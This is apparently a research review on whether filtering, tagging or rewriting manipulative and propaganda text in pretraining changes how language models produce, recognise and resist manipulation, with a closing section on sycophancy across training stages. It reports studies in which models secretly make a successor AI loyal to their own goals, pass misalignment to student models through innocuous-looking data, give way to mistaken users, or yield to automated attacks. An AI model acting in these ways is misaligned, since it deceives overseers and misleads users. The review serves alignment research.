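A model could learn two different things from propaganda. One is a stance, meaning which side it takes on the topics the propaganda covers. The other is a style, meaning how it argues about anything, for example by using slogans, attacking critics or offering false dilemmas. Suppose a developer trains a model on scripted Chinese news and a user then asks these questions:

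| Question | If the model learned only a stance | If it also learned a manipulative style |
|---|---|---|
| Are local elections in China fair? | Says yes | Says yes and questions the motives of anyone who disagrees |
| Should Harlow Bay build a bypass? | Answers as before | Argues with slogans and attacks opponents |

The Llama experiment shows that added propaganda can change a model's stance. It does not test style, because GPT-4o judged only which answer was more favourable. The much smaller effect on questions about other countries suggests that the model learned mostly about China specifically. But a model could write more manipulatively about Germany without becoming more favourable to it, and this measure would not detect that.

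Text that is not manipulative can also shift a model's stance. In a smaller audit of vaccination schedules, Waight and colleagues found signs that public-health messages influence models. They expect an institution to have the most influence when it publishes a lot, uses consistent wording, and writes in a language that is rare in training data and mostly confined to one country, all of which an honest health ministry can do.

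The choice of filter depends on whether models learn only propaganda's stances or also its style. If they learn only stances, a developer could concentrate on the topics that propagandists target, as TildeOpen's developers did with Russian text, or add accurate text about those topics. Removing loaded language from articles about football would then do little. If models also learn the style, propaganda about any subject could make them more manipulative on every subject, which would strengthen the case for labelling persuasion techniques throughout the corpus.

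An experiment could separate the effects of propaganda's stance from those of its style by using propaganda from opposing sides. Researchers could train one copy of a model on equal amounts of manipulative Russian and Ukrainian writing about the war, and another on plain reports of the same events. The opposing stances should roughly cancel out, while any shared style would remain. Annotators could then count persuasion techniques in both copies' answers about unrelated subjects, without knowing which copy wrote each answer. WorldStateMedia could supply some of the text, including 4,066 English articles from controlled Ukrainian outlets and many more from Russian ones, but someone would first have to label which articles are manipulative.

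## Experiments that remove text: does a filtered model still recognise and resist manipulation?

The Llama experiment with scripted Chinese news showed that adding propaganda to a model's training can shift its answers, but not that removing propaganda makes a model less manipulative. A filter could affect three separate outcomes, and might improve one while harming another. The table illustrates them with the earlier paragraph about Mayor Lind, which presents a return to normal burglary figures as a crime wave.

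| Outcome | Situation | What a developer would want |
|---|---|---|
| Producing manipulation | A user asks for an article about crime in Harlow Bay | The model includes the figures for earlier years |
| Recognising manipulation | A user asks whether the paragraph is fair | The model points out the false dilemma and the missing figures |
| Resisting manipulation | A user quotes the paragraph and presses the model to agree that crime is at a record high | The model changes its answer only if the user has better evidence |

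A model trained on few slogans may write fewer of them but also be worse at recognising them. Most of the evidence on this comes from experiments that removed other kinds of text.

### Removing text about AI

The closest controlled experiment is in *Alignment Pretraining*, where researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of mid-training. For one model, they used a blocklist to remove text that discussed AI or portrayed intelligent non-human characters, such as the computer HAL 9000, negatively. The blocklist flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, which the researchers replaced with repeats of documents they had kept. Two other models trained on unfiltered text plus synthetic documents in which AI systems behaved either badly or well. The synthetic documents made up about 1% of the total.

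Each model was then tested on 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI system designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the system's own goals. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in the first column of results, but not those in the second.

| Base model | Misaligned choices, situations covered | Misaligned choices, other situations |
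|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

Removing text helped, but adding good examples helped much more. Many of the good examples describe an AI system that considers a harmful action and rejects it, so they show both the temptation and the reasons for refusing, which are missing from the filtered model's training data.

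All four models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization (DPO). When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model then chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, and the model with good examples did so 9% of the time. The model with bad examples chose it less often than the unfiltered model, although it had chosen it more often before this training. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. Timing seems to matter, because bad examples added only late in base training could leave a lasting increase in misaligned choices.

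This filter targeted documents' content about AI, not their methods of argument. Text about AI may influence a model because it describes how AI assistants behave, and the model is then asked to act as one. An editorial about a mayor contains no such description. In the test, the model chooses between two written options, so the results do not show whether it would write manipulative prose. Each run took about 20,000 H100 hours, too many for the researchers to repeat it with different random seeds. A small difference, such as 45% versus 51%, could therefore be due to chance.

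### Toxicity filters and weaker detection

Toxic text, meaning insults, obscenity and threats, is the best-studied case of filtering by style instead of subject. In an early experiment, *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on versions of a web corpus filtered at different levels of toxicity. Heavier filtering made the models less likely to generate toxic text but worse at identifying it, even after fine-tuning on labelled examples. The models that identified it best were trained on data from an inverse filter, which removed the least toxic documents.

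Longpre and colleagues tested a filter that was not aimed at toxicity and kept only text resembling Wikipedia and books. The models became better at identifying toxicity but also more likely to produce it.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested whether pretraining on toxic text helps later training suppress toxicity. They pretrained models with about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, which made up 0% to 25% of the training data. They then tried several ways of reducing toxicity. The table gives the models' average toxicity, from 0 to 100, on prompts from the ToxiGen dataset.

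| Treatment after pretraining | Clean text only | With 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Steering shifts a model's internal activations away from a direction associated with toxicity while it generates text. Without treatment, the 4chan model was more toxic than the clean one, but after every treatment it was less toxic. The best share of 4chan text was around 10%, above which the benefit from steering began to shrink.

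Li and colleagues think that a model that has seen little toxic text represents toxicity less distinctly from other concepts, so steering against toxicity disturbs those concepts too. Simple classifiers did detect toxicity better from the activations of models trained with 4chan text, but only by about one percentage point on average. Strong steering also harmed general language prediction more in the 4chan model. Weak steering did little harm to either model, so its results are better evidence.

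One of their tests came closer to measuring resistance. It used machine-generated prompts to try to make steered models produce harmful content. The attacks succeeded on 46% of 200 prompts with the clean model and 38.5% with the 4chan model. The difference of 15 prompts could be due to chance, and the attacks didn't rely on persuasion.

Exposure may also do harm. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, pretrained a very small model on artificial sequences in which one of two answer patterns stood for misaligned behaviour. They later fine-tuned it to give the misaligned answer in one narrow area. On the hardest task, a higher share of misaligned answers in pretraining roughly doubled how far the behaviour spread to other areas, from about 7% to 15%. On the easiest task, it made little difference. The sequences had no meaning, so this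 is only a hint that early exposure could make a language model easier to corrupt.

"Toxicity filtering" can also refer to very different filters. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026) applied seven filters to samples from Common Crawl without training any models. One toxicity classifier flagged only 36% of the sentences that another flagged. A list of banned words, many of them sexual, removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. Two propaganda filters might overlap even less, because people find persuasion techniques hard to label consistently. An experiment that used only one filter could not show what removing propaganda does in general.

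### Where the comparison with toxicity fails

Filters have worked best against specialised knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that models trained without text related to biological threats lacked knowledge of those threats and were hard to retrain to acquire it. The researchers speculate that filtering works less well against tendencies such as toxicity, which a model can show without precise knowledge.

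*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests why filtering might harm recognition in one case and not the other. Models trained with medical text filtered out could still distinguish medical from non-medical writing almost as well as unfiltered models. The researchers argue that this only requires separating familiar words from unfamiliar ones. The filtered models struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease, both of which were unfamiliar. Toxicity is hard to recognise because toxic words also occur in harmless contexts, so a filtered model has seen the words but not how people use them to abuse others.

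Manipulation is harder still, because words like "burglaries" and "exploded" are common in honest reporting, so the paragraph about Mayor Lind would contain nothing unfamiliar to a filtered model. A technique filter would also miss calm text that misleads, such as the statistic about vaccinated flu patients. The filtered model might then write more soberly without becoming more honest.

In one respect, filtering may harm a model's ability to recognise manipulation less than its ability to recognise toxicity, because persuasion techniques are so common in ordinary text that a practical filter would leave plenty of examples. But toxicity experiments provide little evidence about resistance, because an insult can hurt people who reject it, while manipulation is meant to change what its target believes, feels or does.

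### Direct tests on propaganda and persuasion

No published experiment appears to have removed propaganda from a pretraining corpus and then measured whether the model produces, recognises or resists manipulation. TildeOpen's developers removed Russian propaganda but did not measure the effect. Developers' safety filters often target other material. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes filters for duplicates, personal data and "not safe for work" content.

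The closest test on propaganda itself used post-training. *When Agents Persuade* collected pairs of articles on the same thesis, one propagandistic and one not, and trained Llama-3.1 to prefer the non-propagandistic one. It then asked the model to write propaganda on new subjects.

| Model | Articles that the detector called propaganda |
|---|---|
| Original Llama-3.1 | 77% |
| After DPO | 28% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 14% |
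| After ORPO, which combines fine-tuning with preference training | 10% |

Some of the remaining cases may be false alarms, like those the detector raised on the original Llama's ordinary articles. Training worked much better than an instruction. When the researchers told GPT-4o not to produce propaganda and then asked for some, the detector flagged 99% of the results. But the study measured only what a model writes when asked for propaganda, so it does not show whether the trained Llama could still recognise propaganda or would mislead users who asked an ordinary question.

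A detector also can't show whether a text changes anyone's mind. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, measured this in 835 people, who gave their positions on ten political questions before and after reading a text about each. The researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on conspiracy web pages and then trained one copy further on persuasive arguments. That copy's texts moved readers 0.30 standard deviations more than the conspiracy-only model's did, a fairly small effect. A filter aimed at conspiracy sites would leave much of this kind of argumentative text in a corpus. Every trained model in the study went through the conspiracy stage, so the effect of the conspiracy pages themselves is unknown.

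### Immunisation with labelled falsehoods

Another approach is to deliberately train a model on falsehoods paired with corrections. Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025), in *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models*, call this immunisation, after the psychological theory that exposure to weakened arguments helps people resist stronger ones. They fine-tuned four models, with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters, on about 30,600 truthful questions and answers mixed with 1,611 false claims, each with a fact-checker's correction.

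On average, the models rejected 76% of new false claims, up from 46%. Raising the dose above the original 5% of the training data brought smaller and smaller gains. For one model, increasing it from 10% to 20% raised rejection only from 83.5% to 85%, while the model's score on a general knowledge test fell by about two points.

Some of the ability to reject false claims carried over to other subjects. After training only on health claims, a model rejected 84% of false health claims, 69% of false science claims and 62% of false political ones. A high rejection rate does not prove that a model can tell true from false, because a model that rejected every claim would score 100%. A better test would include surprising true claims as well. Immunisation targets falsehoods, so it may not help against a true but misleading statistic.

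Raza and colleagues show that a developer can keep harmful text for a purpose, provided the model also learns what is wrong with it. They worked with fine-tuning data, so they did not test what labelled falsehoods would do in pretraining.

### Telling resistance from stubbornness

A model that never changed its answers would resist all manipulation but also reject every valid correction. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) therefore measures separately how often models abandon right answers and wrong ones. A casual but confident rebuttal was especially effective, with a persuasion rate of 84.5%, and it led models to abandon both kinds of answer.

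Suppose three models each start with 70 right answers to 100 two-choice questions. A user then argues for the other option every time.

| Model | Gives up right answers | Gives up wrong answers | Switches overall | Right answers at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gullible | 80% | 80% | 80% | 38 |
| Stubborn | 5% | 5% | 5% | 68 |
| Discerning | 10% | 70% | 28% | 84 |

A test that counted only switches would rank the stubborn model above the discerning one.

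Researchers already have material for testing whether a filtered model resists manipulation. *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (2025) uses facts paired with false alternatives and has one model try to convince another of the false version. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) includes a method for generating user messages that combine a false belief with named persuasion techniques. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* trains models for this skill directly. None of this work shows how removing text from pretraining would affect resistance.

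### A proposed removal experiment

To find out, researchers could pretrain models that differ only in their data:

| Training data | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered corpus | Provides the baseline |
| Technique filter: remove documents that a classifier flags for persuasion techniques | Tests the filter a developer would probably use |
| Matched removal: remove as many unflagged documents of the same topics, genres and lengths | Shows the effect of losing this much political and opinion writing |
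| Checked filter: remove flagged documents only if a larger model, with access to outside evidence, also finds them manipulative | Shows whether keeping honest advocacy matters |
| Added manipulation: keep everything and add more manipulative documents | Tests whether exposure helps, as it did with toxicity |

The researchers would replace all removed text with the same kind of general web text, so that every model trains on the same number of tokens. They should also have people label a sample of each corpus to find out how much manipulation remains. If possible, they should repeat the technique filter with a second classifier.

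All models would then receive the same post-training and be tested before and after it. One version of the post-training should include specific training against manipulation, since the advantage of the 4chan models appeared only after treatment.

To measure whether each model produces manipulative text, the researchers could ask the models for articles on new subjects and have annotators label them without knowing which model wrote each one. They should also test whether the articles leave readers with false beliefs. A change in readers' attitudes is not enough to show manipulation, because a good argument can change attitudes too.

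To test recognition, the models would judge pairs of honest and manipulative texts from the same genre, once with the relevant facts and once without. In *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026), language models generally recognised other models' manipulation on factual questions, but not without access to the source documents.

The resistance test would record right and wrong answers separately, as in the example above. Some messages should use a persuasion technique and others only assert the same claim, to separate the effect of manipulation from ordinary sycophancy.

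If the technique filter reduces manipulative writing no more than matched removal does, the loss of opinion writing probably explains the reduction. If the filter also weakens the model's ability to recognise manipulation, a developer might do better to keep the documents and put labels beside the text.

A pilot with three runs on each of the five datasets would be affordable. Each model in the 4chan study took less than 12 hours on 16 H100 chips, so 15 runs would take under 2,900 chip-hours. Models of that size may be too weak to sustain an argument, so the pilot would mainly test production and recognition. At the scale of *Alignment Pretraining*, the same 15 runs would take about 300,000 chip-hours.

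### Harm that a content filter can miss

The proposed filters all assume that someone can identify harmful training data by reading it. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested a related assumption for fine-tuning data in *Alignment Forecasting*, asking models to predict whether training on a dataset would increase failures such as deception or sycophancy. Prompted directly, Fable 5 had a balanced accuracy of 51%, when guessing would give 50%. A system that combined an AI auditor's reading of the data with other information, such as how often each failure usually appears, reached 70%.

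The researchers then used the system's signals to remove examples from UltraChat, a real collection of chatbot training conversations. In most cases, the resulting models did better on multiple-choice questions about misalignment, but in an audit of open-ended conversations they did little better than models trained on all the data. A propaganda filter could likewise look effective on a multiple-choice test but make little difference in conversation.

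Training on harmless-looking text can also pass one model's bad behaviour to another. Askin and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Llama-3.1-8B to give harmful answers, then had this "teacher" respond to harmless prompts. They used another model to filter out openly misaligned responses and trained a fresh copy of the original Llama, the "student", on the rest. The student gave misaligned answers 58% of the time, compared with 7% for the original model and 83% for the teacher. When the training data was answers to mathematics problems instead, the student's rate was 26%.

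The teacher and student started with identical parameters, so the result does not show that bad behaviour would pass between unrelated models. It also concerns harmful answers in general, not manipulation specifically. But much pretraining text is now synthetic, and a filter that reads only the text might not remove this kind of influence. Developers should therefore test the model that writes synthetic documents as well as the documents.

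## Experiments that tag or rewrite documents instead of deleting them

A developer can tag a manipulative document or have a language model rewrite it instead of deleting it. Both methods have reduced harmful output in small models, but the experiments dealt with toxicity, unsafe requests or general quality, not manipulation. Recent work on false claims also suggests that a model can learn what a document says despite a warning attached to it.

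### Conditional training

The version that later studies build on comes from Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. A classifier scores each sentence, and a program puts a control token in front of it: "good" if the score reaches a threshold and "bad" if it does not. The model then trains on tokens and sentences together by ordinary next-token prediction. For a document with sentences x₁ to xₙ and control tokens c₁ to cₙ, training maximises

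log π(c₁, x₁, …, cₙ, xₙ) = Σᵢ [log π(cᵢ | all earlier text) + log π(xᵢ | all earlier text, cᵢ)]

where π is the probability the model assigns. The second term teaches the model what kind of sentence follows each token. In use, the developer starts the text with the good token, and the model continues with the kind of sentence it learned to expect there.

A technique classifier would probably label the earlier paragraph about Mayor Lind like this:

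| Sentence | Token | What the model learns to write after that token |
|---|---|---|
| "Crime has exploded under Mayor Lind's reckless rule." | Bad | Loaded language |
| "Police recorded 412 burglaries in Harlow Bay last year, up from 290 the year before." | Good | A correct figure that misleads without earlier years |
| "Either voters remove Lind in May, or no family in this town will sleep safely again." | Bad | A false dilemma and an appeal to fear |

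The sum for this paragraph has six terms, starting with log π(bad), log π(sentence 1 | bad) and log π(good | bad, sentence 1). A model conditioned on the good token would write fewer slogans about crime, but it could still mislead with the burglary figures.

To see how tagging differs from deletion, suppose a corpus has 100 sentences that begin "Crime has", and the classifier makes some mistakes.

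| | Continue with "exploded" | Continue with "risen" | Share with "exploded" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked good | 10 | 45 | 18% |
| Marked bad | 40 | 5 | 89% |
| All | 50 | 50 | 50% |

A model that learned these proportions exactly would write "exploded" 18% of the time after the good token. Deleting the 45 sentences marked bad would give the same 18%. So in principle, tagging makes the model's own writing no cleaner than deletion does, but it lets the model learn from those 45 sentences too.

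Korbak and colleagues tested this with models of 124 million parameters, trained on 3.3 billion tokens. The goals were to avoid toxic text, avoid personal data and follow a style guide for Python code. With conditional training, the average toxicity of unprompted text fell from 0.0141 to 0.0011, on a scale from 0 to 1. Filtering was the best or second-best method for reducing unwanted output on every task, but for personal data and code it lowered general ability more than any other method. Conditional training largely preserved the models' performance on language tasks, though not on writing working code.

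The same classifiers scored the training text and the models' output, so the results would not reveal the classifiers' blind spots. The filter also removed whole documents, while the tags applied to single sentences or lines of code, which may explain part of the difference. The tags did not make the models safe against a determined user. When another model searched for prompts that drew out unwanted text, it was still finding more effective ones after ten rounds.

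### Filtering, rewriting and tagging in one recipe

*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) combined several treatments in models with 1.7 billion parameters. Classifiers scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful). The researchers had Llama-3.1-8B rewrite pages scored 1 to 3 to explain the dangers of their subject. They turned pages scored 4 or 5 into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and turned those dialogues into educational articles about ethics.

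They also inserted copies of a warning token at random positions in unsafe passages, equal to 5% of each passage's length. At each step when the model later generates text, a program can discard the half of the possible continuations that the model rates most likely to lead to a warning, then choose among the rest.

The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded as the researchers added each treatment to the previous ones.

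| Training data | Successful harmful requests |
|---|---|
| All pages, untreated | 38.8% |
| Only pages scored 0 | 43.8% |
| Plus rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| Plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| Plus articles about ethics | 20.0% |
| Plus warning tokens | About 8% |

All the models received safety training and then fine-tuning on mathematics problems, which can weaken safeguards. Before the fine-tuning, almost no harmful requests succeeded with any model.

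Deletion alone did worse than no treatment. Maini and colleagues think that a model that has never seen unsafe patterns cannot learn how to respond to them. The same may be true of manipulation, which is a behaviour, unlike the specialised knowledge filtered out in *Deep Ignorance*.

The treatments are cumulative, so the table does not show the effect of rewriting or tagging alone. The refusal dialogues also demonstrate the behaviour that the test measures, so part of their effect may come from adding good examples, as in *Alignment Pretraining*.

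A standard model trained with the warning token only during fine-tuning complied with about 30% of harmful requests. This suggests that tags work better in pretraining, although that model apparently also lacked the rewritten pages and refusals. In a cleaner comparison, Korbak and colleagues also found that tags used throughout pretraining reduced toxicity and personal data more than tags added late. A follow-up, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), reports that adding the safety data at the start of pretraining or a fifth of the way through helps in ordinary use.

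### What happens when the tag is missing

A tag can also record where a document came from. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each page's domain name in front of its text. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained only on such pages averaged 50.3 on ten tests when tested without domain names, compared with 55.7 for an ordinary model. Leaving out the names for the last 10% of training raised the average to 56.7, matching an ordinary model trained on 50% more text.

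Random strings worked as well as domain names in these tests, so the model seems to benefit from knowing which pages belong together. A developer might therefore not need to rate each outlet's credibility for training. They could supply the domain names, let the model learn what each site is like, and then ask for text in the manner of a reliable one. Starting a prompt with Wikipedia's address reduced toxic output. On a test of common knowledge, a trivia site's address raised accuracy from 54.7% to 60.9%, while the address of the forum 4chan lowered it to 53.6%.

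*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) used artificial grammars to compare models trained with and without metadata. When prompts had no metadata, the models trained with it were worse at inferring the hidden properties of a short prompt, but about as good with a long one.

A formula from Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, shows why a missing tag matters. Applied to good and bad tags, it is

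p(next word | context) = p(next word | context, good) × p(good | context) + p(next word | context, bad) × p(bad | context)

In the example about crime, 45% of the sentences were bad, so a model prompted without a tag would write "exploded" with probability 0.18 × 0.55 + 0.89 × 0.45 ≈ 0.50, the same as if the training data had not been tagged. If a user pastes in an angry editorial and the model then assigns a 90% probability to the text being bad, the probability of "exploded" rises to 0.18 × 0.10 + 0.89 × 0.90 ≈ 0.82.

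Castillo and colleagues put the tag in a separate input that the user's text cannot alter, and replace the two labels with 844 features of the text. When an attacker added prompts designed to cancel a chosen concept, their 3-billion-parameter model kept 92% of its score for expressing the concept, while Qwen2.5-3B, steered by an ordinary instruction, kept 26%. An older model fine-tuned to follow steering instructions kept 85%, but lost much more in a stronger attack. None of these tests concerned manipulation.

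*Introspective X Training* (Cui, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used sentences as tags. A language model wrote a one- or two-sentence critique of each document, covering its style, expertise, educational value, accuracy and efficiency. A model with 7.5 billion parameters averaged 55.7 on eight tests after training with critiques in front of some documents, 53.1 with simple labels from "low" to "high", and 49.6 with neither. A critique could also point out that an article omits earlier crime figures, if the model writing it knew them. But the study tested the models on mathematics, coding and general knowledge, so it does not show whether critiques would make a model more honest.

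### Do models learn to trust marked sources?

A source label might also affect which statements a model treats as true. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a model on statements linking made-up names to famous people, such as "xyz" is Cleopatra. One of two random strings came before each statement. Other training examples always agreed with the statements that followed one string and always contradicted those that followed the other.

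The model then trained on new statements, with no other examples to check them against. Its answers later reflected the new statements more when those statements carried the reliable string. The effect was small but statistically significant, and it was stronger in larger models. In one test, though, the model learned even better from statements with an unfamiliar string, a result the researchers could not explain.

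They also varied how well the strings predicted reliability. The model ignored uninformative strings, but when the strings were right 95% of the time, it relied on them more than on whether the other examples agreed with a statement. A model that behaved this way with real outlets could accept a respected newspaper's rare falsehoods and disregard true reports from a low-rated site. The study used only artificial data, not news.

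*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested how source attribution affects the answers of 13 finished open models. Each model received two conflicting tables about a fictional person, place or organisation, with each table attributed to an invented source, and the study measured how the attribution changed the probability of each answer. Overall, government agencies ranked first, followed by newspapers, then private individuals and social media users, which is a poor default for handling state propaganda because it comes from governments.

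Repeating the less trusted source's version could reverse the preference, and the Pravda network relies on mass repetition. Further fine-tuning reduced this effect by up to 79% while keeping at least 72.5% of the original preferences. The sources appeared in the prompt, so the study does not show how much models learn from each kind of source in training. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) describes a benchmark, based on real news sites, that separates misjudging a site's reliability from judging it correctly but not using that judgement. Source tags in training could fail in either way.

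In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest evidence against relying on warnings. They fine-tuned models on documents that flagged a claim as false, such as that the singer Ed Sheeran had won the 100 metres in 2024, and the models came to believe it. According to the news report *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false*, the effect persisted when the documents repeated the denial many times or attributed the claim to a debunked conspiracy site. Corrections such as naming the real winner helped, but the models still showed belief in the six claims 39.9% of the time on average.

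These models may have learned the claim despite the warnings because nothing else in their training contradicted it. Krasheninnikov's model, by contrast, was trained on examples that contradicted one source. The "immunised" models of Raza and colleagues did learn to reject false claims, perhaps because they were trained to give the correction as an answer. In pretraining, other documents about sprinting would also contradict the claim about Sheeran, but if a local falsehood appears in a single document, there may be no others that contradict it.

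### Three ways to rewrite a leaflet

Consider an invented leaflet that the owners of a flour mill handed out in 1921:

> Neighbours! For six days the strikers have stolen the bread from your children's mouths. Every loyal man will stand at the mill gates on Monday.

Suppose the workers had offered to return after one day, but the owners kept the mill shut.

| Treatment | Result |
|---|---|
| Neutralised | A strike at the flour mill has stopped bread supplies for six days. Residents are invited to gather at the gates on Monday. |
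| Annotated | Neighbours! For six days the strikers have stolen the bread from your children's mouths [loaded language; appeal to fear]. Every loyal man [appeal to values] will stand at the mill gates on Monday. |
| Placed in a commentary | In 1921, the mill's owners accused strikers of having "stolen the bread from your children's mouths". They did not say that the workers had offered to return after one day. |

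The neutral version keeps the dates and the event but loses the owners' voice and the evidence of how they tried to turn neighbours against the strikers. Worse, it makes a partisan accusation look like a plain report, so readers have less reason to doubt blame that is still misleading.

Annotating the leaflet keeps its full text and teaches the model to connect wording with techniques. But trained annotators often disagree about the labels, and the labels don't teach the model that the owners kept the mill shut. The model is also still trained to predict the slogans.

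Only the commentary corrects the false impression. But someone has to find the workers' offer in another source, and a language model writing the commentary might invent the offer. Most of the leaflet's words are gone, including the call to gather at the gates, which a historian would want to know about.

Maini and colleagues print an example of such losses. The original page describes a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, and adds that such postcards were popular souvenirs. In the rewrite, a child asks a parent about a picture of "some people hanging from trees", and the parent explains that lynchings were a painful part of the country's history. The printed part of the dialogue omits the town and the year. It also omits the popularity of the souvenirs, which is evidence of how openly people accepted the crime. The rewrite adds the trees, although the mob hanged its victims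 from a light pole.

Maini and colleagues found that models trained with the rewritten data did about as well as models trained on raw web text on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. That is reassuring about general knowledge, but those tests would not detect the loss of small details, such as a mention of a souvenir postcard.

Most direct measurements of rewriting are of tone. In *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026), all but a small share of a model's rewrites of toxic text were non-toxic. *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language* (2024) measures how much models strengthen or weaken persuasive language when they rewrite a text, including when they are only meant to paraphrase it. Neither measure shows whether the rewrites keep the facts. The study of biased Wikipedia sentences discussed earlier comes closer, since it found that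 models made many changes beyond those the editors had made.

Researchers could measure fidelity directly by extracting the factual claims from each original and its rewrite, then counting those the rewriter dropped, changed or added. They should count attributions separately, because "the strikers stole the bread" and "the owners said the strikers stole the bread" are different claims.

### Deletion, tagging and rewriting compared

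The earlier example of a detector that flagged 57,500 of a million documents shows how each method handles mistakes.

| | Deletion | Tagging | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49,500 honest documents flagged by mistake | Lost | Kept, but marked as bad | Altered, with possible new errors |
| 2,000 manipulative documents missed | Remain in training | Remain in training, marked as good | Remain in training |
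| Facts in flagged documents | Lost unless they appear elsewhere | Kept, along with any falsehoods | Depends on the rewriter |
| Extra computing, with the assumptions below | About 0.5% of training | About 0.5% | About 5% |

When honest documents are wrongly flagged, tagging preserves knowledge better than the other methods. It preserves style less well, because a model conditioned on the good token would still treat few of the wrongly flagged speeches and charity appeals as examples to follow. The bad token would also be a weak sign of manipulation, since 86% of the documents marked bad would be honest.

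The compute estimates use the approximation that Cui and colleagues adopt, in which a model needs 6 operations per parameter for each token it trains on and 2 for each token it reads or writes. With a 7-billion-parameter trained model and a 100-million-parameter classifier, labelling takes (2 × 0.1) / (6 × 7) ≈ 0.5% of the compute used for training. If an 8-billion-parameter rewriter reads the flagged 5.75% of the text and writes the same amount, it adds about 4% of training compute. Generating text is slower than reading it, so rewriting would take more computing time than this estimate implies.

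Detailed labels take much more computing to produce. Castillo and colleagues estimate that labelling enough text for a single pass through the data would take about half as much computing as pretraining. Gao and colleagues used about 1,500 GPU-hours to have a model write short topic labels, roughly as many as it took to train their 1.6-billion-parameter model.

No published experiment appears to have compared deletion, tagging and rewriting on manipulative pretraining text. The direct comparison of tagging with deletion covers toxicity, personal data and code style, and the evidence for rewriting comes from a broad mixture of unsafe pages. Maini and colleagues based their refusal dialogues on harmful requests that include deception and disinformation, but the overall success rates do not show how much the treatment helped with those.

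The removal experiment proposed earlier could fill this gap with two more versions of the corpus, one that tags the flagged documents and one that rewrites them. Researchers should test the model trained on the tagged version both with and without the good token, because users of a finished assistant will not type it.

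## Where sycophancy and persuasive style appear during training

Treating pretraining documents will help most if a model learns the unwanted behaviour from them. Testing checkpoints shows when a behaviour appears, but not what causes it. Suppose a model gives way to mistaken users 30% of the time before a training stage and 60% of the time after it. The stage may have introduced chat transcripts, more mathematics and a new learning rate together. It may also have brought out behaviour the model had already learned from earlier text. To find the cause, researchers would have to restart training from the earlier checkpoint and change one thing at a time.

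### Three models and three tests of sycophancy

Many researchers blame preference training for sycophancy, because the people whose choices guide it tend to prefer agreeable answers. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, checked this with three small open models whose developers published a checkpoint after each main stage. They used three tests:

- SycEval asks a mathematical or medical question, then objects to the answer, sometimes citing an invented paper. The score is the share of objections that turn a correct answer into a wrong one.
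- The Perez test has a user state an opinion and ask which of two positions the model supports. The score is the share of answers that side with the user.
- ELEPHANT asks for personal advice. The score averages how often the model validates the user's feelings, avoids direct guidance or accepts a doubtful premise.

| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
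| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 66% | 53% | 48% | 43% |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 7B | 78% | 61% | 64% | 68% |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 8B | 59% | 51% | 45% | 46% |
| Perez | SmolLM3 3B | 71% | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| Perez | OLMo 3 7B | 72% | 80% | 82% | 94% |
| Perez | Tülu 3 8B | 72% | 85% | 92% | 94% |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41% | 77% | 74% | 75% |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 7B | 53% | 84% | 88% | 87% |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 8B | 48% | 75% | 74% | 74% |

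In all nine comparisons, the SFT checkpoint's score was at least 92% of the preference-trained checkpoint's. Preference training raised the score in only four, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

The 92% slightly overstates the importance of SFT, because a model that ignored the user's opinion would score about 50% on the Perez test. Tülu 3 scored 35 points above 50% after SFT and 42 points above it after preference training, so the SFT checkpoint had 83% of the later amount. OLMo 3 scored 30 points above 50% after SFT and 44 points above it in its final version, so its SFT checkpoint had 68%. More than half of OLMo 3's rise from base to final model came in a reinforcement learning stage after preference training. Preference training was therefore not the main cause of sycophancy in these models, but later training still mattered.

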